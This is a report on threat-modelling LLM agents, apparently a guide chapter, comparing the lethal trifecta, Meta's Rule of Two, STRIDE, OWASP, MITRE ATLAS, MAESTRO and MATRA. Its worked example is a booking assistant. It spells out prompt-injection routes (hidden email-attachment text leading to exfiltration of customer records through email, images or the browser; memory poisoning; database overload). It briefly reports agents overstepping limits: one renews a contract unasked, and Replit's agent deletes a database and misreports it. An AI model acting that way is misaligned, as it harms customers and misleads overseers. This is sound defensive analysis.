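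Closing one channel doesn't stop the leaks, so it helps to count every combination of leak, input and channel. Three kinds of leak, six inputs and six channels make 108 routes. Turning on the sandbox and cutting off its network access closes the shell's channel, which removes 18 routes and leaves 90. The table above would be the same with the sandbox on, because each leak could still use the other five channels.

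### Paths with no attacker

The right-hand column covers mistakes. The bottom row is the place for an example from Van hamme and colleagues, in which the assistant cancels paid bookings because it left a condition out of a database command. As a result, customers receive wrong cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed transactions, and the reporting dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

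Accidental leaks of source code and of customer data both stay in the table, although in their assessment neither applies to this deployment. That assessment seems too generous, because the assistant answers support email and can look up every customer. It could easily send one customer another's booking, much as Google's example agent emails the wrong "Mike". Only tricking customers out of their passwords is removed, because it requires somebody who wants the passwords.

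A mistaken action can also stay within every technical limit. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices its document-signing software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. To find actions like this, the reviewer has to compare the tools with the purpose entry. For instance, the booking assistant is allowed to deploy fixes to the staging server, so the reviewer should ask whether the deployment scripts in its workspace could also reach the live site.

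### Screening with the lethal trifecta

Working through 61 pairs takes time, so a team with many agents may first want to know which ones need this analysis. The team can use three published rules to decide more quickly.

The first test, for private data, untrusted content and external communication, comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), and the Frontier Model Forum also describes it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", counts any web request as external communication, even one that loads an image. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and could expose that code in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

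The booking assistant has all three parts of the trifecta. It needs private data to investigate a customer's problem and untrusted content to answer support email, so the outward channels are the natural thing to cut. According to Willison, vendors have usually cut these channels too when researchers reported such attacks.

Cutting all six is difficult. Besides the sandbox, Van hamme and colleagues recommend a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes data-carrying web addresses from the assistant's replies. Neither stops the browser from opening such a web address. The attacker they have in mind is also a malicious customer, whose email address would be on the list because the assistant has to reply to customers. Other people's records could then go out in an ordinary-looking reply. To prevent that, the developer would have to limit what the assistant can look up while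 it answers a customer, perhaps to that customer's own bookings.

### The Agents Rule of Two

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the owner of Facebook proposed a rule that also covers damage to systems. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
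- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context that excludes the earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

Meta credits Willison's trifecta and an older rule for Chromium browser programmers as inspirations. That rule, which dates from 2019, allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted by Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

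The booking assistant breaks the rule because it has all three of Meta's properties and carries out tool calls without asking. Meta's example of a travel assistant suggests one fix. That agent searches the web and holds a user's private information, so a person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent may not visit web addresses that it constructed itself. Restricting the booking assistant's web addresses in the same way would close the browser channel that the approved-recipient list leaves open.

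Alternatively, the developer could divide the work between two sessions. One would answer support email without a shell and with access only to the sender's own bookings. The other would take the developer's orders and use the shell, but never open email or web pages. This second session would still have [A] as well as [B] and [C], because it would read names and notes that customers had typed into the database. Meta's example of an internal coding agent deals with this by filtering data according to who wrote it, and the developer would need something similar.

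### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's guide for companies offers three measures instead of a pass mark. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

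The booking assistant's reachable surface includes the workstation, the production database, every recipient it can write to and every service it can access with the keys in its workspace. A reviewer can't tell from the specification what those services are and would have to ask. With the sandbox off and no confirmations, almost no controls limit the harm, so the blast radius is almost as wide as the surface.

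Van hamme and colleagues describe a good candidate for the maximum completed effect. A customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads them, queries the other customers' records and sends the results out, all within a single turn, so the developer has no chance to intervene.

Suppose the developer then insists on approving every outgoing email. The booking assistant could still leak the records through an image in its Telegram reply, so its maximum completed effect would be unchanged. OpenAI describes a similar agent that reads customer files and drafts replies, and points out that approving the sending step doesn't undo the reading or block other routes.

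### Where the rules disagree

As specified, the assistant does badly on all three rules. They come apart when the developer changes the design.

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | All three present | All three present, so it needs supervision | Customers' records leave in one turn |
| Can send nothing outside, but can still change the database | Two present | All three present, so it needs supervision | An attacker disables the platform or corrupts its records |
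| Reads nothing that an outsider wrote | Two present | Two present, so it may run unsupervised | A mistaken command cancels every booking |

The second design is open to an attack that the trifecta doesn't cover. In another of Van hamme and colleagues' scenarios, the developer asks the assistant to research a web page that contains an injected instruction. The assistant then runs a query that matches every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the query produces 100 million rows and uses up the database's capacity until the platform fails for all customers. No data leaves the system. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) accepted that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of "change state".

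Willison also objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled each combination of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

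Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes the rule less of a three-way choice, because a tool that can alter the production database gives the agent both [B] and [C] by itself. For an agent with such a tool, the reviewer only needs to check whether an outsider's text can reach the agent.

The third design has no attacker, and both the trifecta and the Rule of Two would let the assistant run unsupervised. Meta states that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. OpenAI's measures do cover mistakes, because they concern what the agent could complete for any reason. But they set no threshold, so two reviewers could agree on the maximum completed effect and still disagree about whether to accept it. They also require the reviewer to know which controls really work, whereas a reviewer can apply the other two rules to the specification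 in a few minutes.

Memory causes a further problem for the Rule of Two, because Meta applies the rule to one session at a time. An assistant that reads a malicious web page in one session could save a false note, and could follow that note in a later session where it has access to the database and reads nothing from outside. Each session might appear to have only two of the properties. The developer would have to count memory as an untrustworthy input in the later session, or clear it between sessions.

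## Choosing a threat-modelling method

The booking assistant's list of 61 pairs is built from nine harmful actions, so it omits any harm outside those nine. For example, none of them covers a dispute over who requested an action. If 30 bookings disappear overnight, the developer may have no way to tell whether a customer's email caused it, the assistant made a mistake, or the developer requested it and forgot.

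Established threat-modelling methods give reviewers a set of harms, causes or attack techniques to compare with their own list. The methods differ a lot in how much a team must know about the agent before starting.

### STRIDE

STRIDE comes from Microsoft, and its letters stand for six kinds of threat. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto baseline for threat modelling.

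| Threat | Meaning | Example in the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger gives orders over Telegram as if they were the developer |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An attacker plants a false note in memory |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove who did it | Nobody can establish who ordered a cancellation |
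| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it | Customers' records leave in the address of an image |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A huge query exhausts the database |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one isn't supposed to have | A customer's email makes the assistant run shell commands |

Reviewers ask which of the six threats could affect each element of the data flow diagram. They usually check outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Data stores get the same checks as data flows, plus repudiation if they hold logs, and processes get all six. The number of checks grows quickly. One business system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, which makes at least 166 checks.

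The specification supplies most of a first diagram. Reviewers can take the outside parties from the permitted interactions, the data stores from the data sources, and many of the processes from the tools. But the specification has no field for logs, so reviewers can't assess the risk of repudiation without asking for more information. The developer of the booking assistant would need to find out whether OpenClaw records which message led to each command, and whether the shell could delete that record.

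At the end, the reviewers have a list of threats for each element, but no ranking and no fixes. The list may also have gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an older study in which Scandariato and colleagues found STRIDE fairly slow and prone to missed threats. They also cite more recent work in which Mbaka and colleagues found that written descriptions were sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging whether a STRIDE analysis was complete. This is mildly encouraging for a team starting from a written page, although it concerns checking a finished analysis rather than producing one.

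### OWASP's two lists of agent threats

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, describes 17 threats to agents in *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025). A team finds the relevant ones by answering six yes-or-no questions, and each yes adds a group of threats.

| Question about the agent | Threats if the answer is yes | Answer for the booking assistant |
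|---|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; untraceable actions | Yes, like any LLM agent |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; false information that builds on itself | Yes, from the tools and data sources |
| Does it act through tools? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply chain compromise | Yes, from the tools |
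| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation of users or agents | Yes, presumably, but the page doesn't explain how it checks who is writing |
| Does it need people in order to function? | Overwhelmed human reviewers; manipulation of users | Yes, because the developer instructs it |
| Does it rely on other agents? | Poisoned messages between agents; attacks on delegation; rogue agents | No, from the permitted interactions |

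Fourteen of the 17 threats remain for the booking assistant. In one of them, an attacker wears down a human reviewer with approval requests. This can't happen yet because the assistant never asks for approval, but it could once the developer added approvals.

OWASP illustrates each threat with short scenarios, which are often more useful than the threat names. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. In another, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free. In an example about office assistants, an injected instruction makes the agent search a user's data and send the results to the attacker in a calendar invitation. A reviewer who had listed only email and web requests as ways for data to leave the system would then know to add the calendar.

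Some of the countermeasures are more practical than others. A small team could destroy the sandbox after each tool call, or make a tool available only while the agent needs it. OWASP also recommends checking every new memory against trusted sources by "probabilistic truth-checking", which would be closer to a research project.

OWASP deliberately leaves out threats that aren't specific to agents and refers readers to its other guides. A team that used only these 17 threats might therefore overlook an ordinary security flaw in the booking website.

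OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which also dates from December 2025, is shorter. John Sotiropoulos co-leads it, and Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explains the ten entries:

1. Goal hijack: planted text changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent inherits or passes on more authority than it should have.
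4. Supply chain vulnerabilities: an outside tool, prompt or model contains something malicious.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information steers later decisions.
7. Insecure communication between agents: an attacker forges or alters their messages.
8. Cascading failures: one fault spreads through linked agents.
9. Exploitation of human trust: people approve something harmful because the agent sounds sure.
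10. Rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose.

A one-page specification is enough for a first pass through the ten risks on OWASP's list. Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 still label the list a release candidate, and some names vary between slides. For example, "Agent Goal Hijack" also appears as "Agent Behavior Hijack". A team should take the wording from the current list on OWASP's website and record which version it used.

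It also shouldn't read entries so literally that it skips ones that apply. Cascading failures are relevant to the booking assistant even though it works with no other agents, because if it wrongly cancels bookings, the error spreads to the payment software and the reporting dashboard.

The categories overlap too, so it isn't worth arguing for long about where a threat belongs. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading accounts about it. OWASP files this accident under supply chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos uses it as his example of a rogue agent.

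### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and includes examples and countermeasures.

ATLAS contains no procedure for analysing a particular agent, so a team needs to derive some attack paths from the specification before it can look up each step in the catalogue. For the malicious attachment that makes the booking assistant send out customers' records, the team would look up prompt injection for the first step and data exfiltration for the last. The entries give the team standard names that security colleagues will recognise, and sometimes a variation on the attack that it hadn't considered. ATLAS is less useful for accidents because it catalogues what attackers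 do.

An entry in a catalogue also doesn't mean that anyone has tried the attack on a working agent. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and released code or other materials. Most of the evidence in those 22 concerned attacks on prompts, memory and tools, usually against a single agent. Attacks that exploit people's trust, involve complicated groups of agents or unfold over a long time had received less attention. The researchers note that studies outside their sample may fill some of these gaps. For an agent like the booking assistant, which works alone and has a memory and powerful tools, the best-tested threats are also the most relevant.

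### MAESTRO

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) compared STRIDE and five other established methods and concluded that they did not adequately cover autonomy, attacks on machine learning or interactions between agents. He then proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome).

A team using MAESTRO first divides its system into seven layers, then goes through Huang's list of threats for each layer. Next it looks for attacks that cross between layers. It then rates the risks, plans and implements countermeasures, and keeps monitoring the system. The table shows how much of the necessary information is in the booking assistant's specification.

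| Layer | In the booking assistant | What the specification contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Anthropic's Claude | Nothing |
| 2. Data operations | Database, inbox, files and memory | Most of it, under data sources |
| 3. Agent frameworks | OpenClaw and its tools | The tools, but not OpenClaw's settings |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The developer's workstation, with the sandbox off | The workstation only |
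| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, alerts and any approvals | Nothing |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, permissions and privacy duties | The existence of a file with logins |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, Telegram, email and outside services | Most of it, under permitted interactions |

The page is therefore adequate for about three of the seven layers. The team would have to look in the agent's configuration for much of the rest.

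Looking across layers is probably the most useful step, because a reviewer who examines each layer separately could miss how threats in different layers connect. For example, a customer's email (layer 7) could plant a false note in memory (layer 2), and the note could later make the assistant run a shell command (layer 3) using the production login (layer 6).

Huang designed MAESTRO for groups of agents. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a guide based on OWASP material, adapts it for agents that work alone. All seven layers still apply, but the team can skip threats such as collusion and forged messages between agents. If one agent handles many requests at once, the team should still check whether those runs could interfere through a shared database. The guide recommends extra attention to the model, tools and authorisation, partly because no second agent will catch an invented figure before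 it reaches other systems. It estimates that listing possible attackers takes 15 to 30 minutes for a single agent, compared with one to two hours for a group.

The guide and Huang's article differ on what belongs in layer 6. Huang's threats for that layer all concern AI agents that do security work, such as one that looks for intruders. The guide uses the layer for credentials, permissions and audit trails. The booking assistant has no security agent, so its developer would find nothing relevant in Huang's list, but the guide would lead them to examine the production database login.

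In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tried MAESTRO on an agent they had built to monitor a computer network. They assigned ten threats to MAESTRO's layers, scored each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation, and multiplied the three scores. Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker floods the agent with data, scored the maximum of 27. Three other threats scored 18, including manipulation of the agent's step-by-step reasoning.

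They then tested two of the threats. For resource exhaustion, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets a second, and the agent's dashboard updates slowed considerably, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for the delay. For memory poisoning, they altered the agent's historical log file and report that this also degraded its performance.

The tests are evidence that the agent had these weaknesses, but they don't show much about whether MAESTRO finds more threats than a simpler method, because Zambare and colleagues didn't compare it with one. They also applied the layers inconsistently. Four of the ten threats have different primary layers in two of the paper's tables. Supply chain compromise, for instance, is under security and compliance in one and data operations in the other. This is a reason for a team not to rely heavily on the layer it has chosen for a threat.

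### The Agentic Risk and Capability framework

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework meant for central teams that oversee many agents. The framework comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

The agent's developers describe its components, design and capabilities. Components are its model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents work together if there are several, who has access to what, and monitoring. Capabilities are what the agent can do on its own. The framework lists 13 of these, such as running code, searching the internet and carrying out business transactions.

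Each item leads to entries in a risk register. The team scores those risks from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keeps the ones that reach its organisation's thresholds. It then applies the controls recommended for those risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The length of the final list of risks depends partly on the organisation's appetite for risk. In one worked example, a web research agent starts with 38 possible risks, of which ten reach the company's thresholds and lead to 17 controls. In another, an agent that builds and deploys simple web apps starts with 48 risks and keeps 25. The second agent has more dangerous capabilities, but its company is also more cautious and acts on a likelihood of 3, whereas the first company requires a 4.

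Khoo and colleagues start from capabilities because several tools may do the same thing and one tool may do many things. The booking assistant's shell, for example, is a single entry in the specification, but it gives the assistant the capabilities of code execution, file and data management, and system management. Altogether the assistant has at least eight of the 13 capabilities. It has "official communication" (sending messages on an organisation's behalf without human oversight) because it answers customers' email by itself.

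The specification covers the agent's tools, memory and most of its capabilities. It omits the model and the agent's instructions, and it is weak on design because it has no field for monitoring and often lacks detail about access controls. The basic approach suits a short form, and Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare their agents' capabilities on simple forms or checklists for a central team to review.

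Accidents fit more easily into this framework than into most of the others. Every risk in the register has one of three causes: the agent fails by itself, somebody manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. For the risk of overwriting or deleting database tables, Khoo and colleagues cite the Replit accident and list both agent failure and manipulation as possible causes. These categories seem to suit the accident better than supply chain attacks or rogue agents.

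However, the register mostly deals with capabilities one at a time. Khoo and colleagues mention risks that arise from combinations of capabilities, but leave them to the assessment of remaining risk at the end. For agents, these combinations are often the main problem, as in the lethal trifecta, so a team using the framework should still work out attack paths. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework empirically yet.

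### A trial of three methods at a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues provide some of the limited evidence on how methods perform on a real system. Their July 2026 study took place at a small or medium-sized company whose system reads customers' emails and writes customised market reports. Language models help to process PDF attachments and emails, prepare customer records and generate the reports.

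The researchers searched an academic database in June 2025 and found 337 publications, from which they eventually selected three methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework combines STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning.
- ADMIn concentrates on attacks against datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific items, such as prompts and models, to a data flow diagram. Its software then suggests threats from sources that include MITRE ATLAS.

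They applied all three methods to four processes in the system and the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on language models in general and differs from the agentic lists.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
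| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four of the nine applicable categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework found them in three. All three missed the other five categories, two of which matter especially for agents. Excessive agency means a model has more power than its task requires. Improper output handling means other software uses the model's output without checking it, for example by running it as a command.

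According to the researchers, the methods did best on threats that involve inputs or direct interaction with a model. The threat categories the methods missed require people to think about the wider architecture, outside suppliers and human behaviour. For instance, none of the three methods has a threat catalogue or diagram symbols that explicitly cover third-party machine-learning libraries.

The set-up may also have contributed. The researchers examined only the processes that use AI and their immediate data flows, which may have excluded places where other software acts on a model's output. The system appears to follow a fairly fixed workflow, with less freedom than an agent that can run any shell command, so there may have been less excessive agency to find. The researchers also left out any unclear match between a threat and an OWASP category.

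This caution probably affected the result for prompt injection. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion attacks, in which an attacker manipulates an input to change a model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. That seems very similar to prompt injection, but the framework was not counted as covering prompt injection in the comparison.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods. They had read a report on the methods but hadn't used them, so they were giving first impressions. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven measures, including effort, and all three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people. One developer described prompt injection as "a real eye-opener", and another said that templates would make the work much easier.

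One system and seven people are too few to rank methods in general. The researchers also didn't test MAESTRO, the Agentic Risk and Capability framework or OWASP's agentic lists, so we don't know whether any of these would have found the missing categories.

### Whether STRIDE can handle agents

People who write about agent security often say STRIDE isn't suitable for agents. Huang considers it a reasonable starting point that needs "significant augmentation". OWASP similarly says teams must expand STRIDE or map it to AI vulnerabilities. Zambare and colleagues go further and call it inadequate because it treats a system's architecture as fixed and doesn't model reasoning or unexpected behaviour.

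Many agent threats fit into STRIDE, though often under another name. Memory poisoning is tampering with a data store. A prompt injection that gets an agent to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do is an elevation of privilege. Resource overload is denial of service, a fake agent is spoofing, and an untraceable action is repudiation. The two threats that Zambare and colleagues tested are also easy to classify, as denial of service and tampering. In the company trial, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues noted that STRIDE's tampering category could cover data poisoning.

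Other threats fit STRIDE less well. Its six categories all suggest someone doing something they shouldn't, but the booking assistant has permission to change bookings and could cancel paid ones by mistake. A reviewer could call the result tampering, but might not think of it while looking for attackers. STRIDE also has no obvious category for an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as the invoice agent in OpenAI's example that tries to renew a software subscription. Nor does it have an obvious category for a person who trusts an agent's confident explanation and approves a fraudulent payment, or for several agents that together produce a harmful result although each is working normally.

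Nobody seems to have published a detailed defence of STRIDE for agents, but its supporters could make some good arguments. STRIDE classifies what goes wrong, and a new technique can cause an old kind of harm. SQL injection, for example, has no category of its own. Supporters could also argue that some failures come from a poor diagram. If reviewers draw the model as a process that may follow any instruction it reads, and mark the support inbox as untrusted, they will probably notice that an email could reach the shell. The company trial also doesn't show that newer methods are better at finding excessive agency, because the two methods that don't build on STRIDE missed it too.

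These replies are limited because a category mainly helps reviewers who already know about the attack, and many people don't know that ordinary text can take control of an agent. The developer who found prompt injection an eye-opener was working on a system that reads strangers' emails, and could have looked at "elevation of privilege" next to the inbox and seen nothing to worry about. Some tool builders have therefore extended STRIDE. ASTRIDE, for example, adds a letter for attacks on AI agents.

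The claim that STRIDE can't handle agents is too strong, but a team unfamiliar with agent attacks shouldn't use it without a list of them. Better evidence would come from giving similar groups of reviewers the same agent, with and without such a list, and counting the threats they find, but no one appears to have done this.

### Which method to use with only the page

The table compares the methods for a team that hasn't yet looked beyond the specification. Nobody appears to have timed them all on the same agent, so the effort column is a judgement.

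| Method | Input, and how much the page supplies | Effort | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A data flow diagram; most of a first draft | Moderate, and rises with the size of the diagram | Accidents, and attacks the reviewers have never heard of |
| OWASP's 17 agent threats | Answers to six questions; most of them | Low | Ordinary software flaws |
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A general description of the agent; enough for a first pass | Very low | Anything outside the ten |
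| MITRE ATLAS | Attack paths; the team can derive them from the page | Low for each path | Accidents |
| MAESTRO | Details of seven layers; about three of them | High, but lower for a single agent | Layers for which the team has no information |
| Agentic Risk and Capability framework | Components, design and capabilities; the tools, the memory and most of the capabilities | Moderate, once somebody has set up the register and thresholds | Combinations of capabilities |

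OWASP's six questions are the best starting point when the team has only the one-page specification. They take little preparation, and the scenarios explain attacks the team may not know about. The team can then draw a simple diagram and go through STRIDE's six categories for each tool and data source, which also covers the ordinary parts of the system that OWASP leaves out. Neither method finds accidents well, so the team should keep the pairs for honest mistakes on its own list.

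For the booking assistant, OWASP's questions would add at least two concerns to the 61 pairs. One is the lack of any reliable record of who ordered what. The other is the supply chain, since the specification doesn't mention whether the developer has installed add-on skills. STRIDE would then lead the reviewers to the website's booking form, where an ordinary security flaw could expose customers' details without involving the assistant.

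An organisation with dozens of agents may prefer the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, because a central team can maintain one register for all of them. MAESTRO and MATRA make more sense once the team has the configuration files. MATRA, from Van hamme and colleagues, uses attack trees to rate risks.

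## Rating the risks and deciding whether to deploy

The booking assistant's 61 pairs are all feasible, but not equally urgent. With MATRA, the method from Van hamme and colleagues, a team starts from the assets and the data flow diagram, rates the harms, builds attack trees and works out a score from 1 to 9 for each harm. The team can then rescore each harm with different controls in place to see which ones help.

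### Rating the harms

For each asset, the team asks what it would cost the business to lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality fails when data reaches the wrong people, integrity when someone or something changes the data wrongly, and availability when the people who need the asset can't use it. The people who run the business should answer, because a security analyst may not know what a day without bookings costs. There are three grades:

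- Low: limited disruption or loss, with a quick and simple recovery.
- Moderate: noticeable disruption or loss, and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources.
- High: major disruption, or serious financial or reputational harm, with a slow or impossible recovery.

The answer may depend on who or what causes the harm, so the team first lists the plausible causes. Van hamme and colleagues keep four for the booking assistant: a malicious customer with little technical skill, a competitor with moderate skill, an opportunistic outsider whose skill is between theirs, and accidents. They recommend always including accidents when an agent can run tools by itself.

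Eight of the nine harms in the case study had a High impact rating, and the ninth, false notes in memory, had a Moderate one. The order of priority therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood.

### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram of how a harmful outcome could come about. The harm is at the top. Below it are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve to cause the harm, and below each objective are the techniques and concrete routes that could achieve it. The team finds techniques in catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and takes the routes from its own data flow diagram.

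This is a simplified tree for the theft of customers' records by a malicious customer:

```
Customers' records reach the attacker (requires both objectives)
|
+-- Objective 1: make the assistant follow the attacker
|     +-- Indirect prompt injection
|           +-- hidden text in an attachment to a support email
|
+-- Objective 2: get the records out
      +-- Through a tool
      |     +-- web request from the shell
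      |     +-- email
      +-- Through the assistant's reply on Telegram
            +-- image that the app fetches by itself
            +-- link that the developer has to click
```

Trees for accidents have the same structure, but the first condition is that the model makes a mistake, and the second is that the mistake takes effect. For example, a wrong database command does not damage the records if the database rejects it.

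### From routes to a score

The team rates each route in two ways. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the route requires.

| Attacker's skill | Easy route | Moderately hard route | Hard route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

Residual likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the controls in place. It is High if no control applies. The team then combines the two ratings.

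| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For each objective, the team takes the highest likelihood among its routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest. It then takes the lowest of these likelihoods, because the attacker must achieve every objective and is limited by the hardest. Finally, it combines that likelihood with the impact.

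| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |

Accidents need no skill, so the team replaces capability fit with an estimate of how often the mistake happens. This estimate caps the likelihood of that route, even if nothing would stop the mistake from taking effect.

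A harm with High impact never scores below 3, however much the controls reduce its likelihood. A company that required a Low rating would also have to reduce the impact, for instance by giving the agent access to fewer records.

### Stealing customers' records

The malicious customer has little skill. If the ways of getting the records out are moderately hard, the capability fit is Moderate, and the combination table leaves each residual likelihood unchanged.

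| Route or objective | Default settings | Container without network access | Container, email allow-list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request from the shell | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image in the reply | High | High | Low |
| Link in the reply | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Objective 2: highest of the four | High | High | Low |
| Objective 1: injection | High | High | High |
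| Lower of the two objectives | High | High | Low |
| Score, with High impact | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Cutting off network access for the container, OpenClaw's sandbox, blocks only the web request from the shell. Email and Telegram replies don't pass through the container, so the attacker can use either instead and the score stays at 9.

Van hamme and colleagues rate every way out as Low once an email allow-list and a filter for data-carrying web addresses in replies (output sanitisation) are added to the container, which lowers the score to 3. The likelihood of injection remains High because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job.

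The score of 3 looks too low, because the assistant could still send the records out through the browser. If that route belongs in the tree and is rated High, the score goes back to 9.

The score also depends on the attacker's skill. Van hamme and colleagues describe the malicious customer's attack as needing little more than a convincing message. If the routes are easy, the capability fit is High, and under their tables the same controls reduce the likelihood only to Moderate, giving a score of 6. The score would also be 6 for a moderately skilled competitor using moderately hard routes, so a team should record which attacker a score refers to.

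### Corrupting bookings by mistake

The second scenario is the mistaken command that cancels paid bookings along with unpaid ones. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of such a mistake as Moderate. The likelihood that the mistake takes effect is High because the assistant can change any record. The lower of the two ratings, Moderate, combines with High impact to give a score of 6.

A read-only database login lowers the likelihood that the mistake takes effect to Low and the score to 3, although the model is just as likely to make the mistake. The container does not reduce this risk because the assistant still needs access to the database.

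The High impact rating in this scenario is debatable. The researchers' table rates database corruption High when an attacker causes it but Moderate when it happens by accident. Their method takes the highest rating from any cause, so the accident gets the attacker's rating. With the Moderate rating, the scores would be 4 and 2. Using the highest rating is cautious, but it could rank an accident above an attack that deserves attention first.

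Because updating bookings is one of the assistant's tasks, the developer may prefer another of the researchers' suggestions, in which the database makes each change provisionally and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent. If the developer expected to cancel 30 bookings and saw that the command would cancel 400, they could reject it. The researchers don't score this control, and its effectiveness would depend on the developer reading the number. Backups could also lower the impact grade, which depends partly on how hard it is to recover.

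A third scenario, the injected query that overloads the same database, scores 9 and needs different controls. The score falls to 3 if the database limits how long a query can run, rejects queries with high estimated resource use and caps the number of connections.

### How far to trust the scores

Every rating in these examples is a judgement by the assessors. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that they chose coarse scales to limit the effect of subjectivity and that anyone can inspect and challenge the rating of each route. They also suggest that results from attack tests or operational logs could improve the ratings. A team that has attacked its own agent should use those results when rating its risks.

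Coarse scales also hide differences in risk. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, but a reviewer might reasonably rate injection as High for both. Similarly, the container closes a real attack route, but the score doesn't change.

Taking the highest and then the lowest likelihood can understate a risk. If an attacker has three independent ways to achieve an objective, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 66%, but the team would rate the objective based on a 30% chance. The rule can also overstate a risk. If an attack needs two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds only 25% of the time, but the team would rate it based on a 50% chance.

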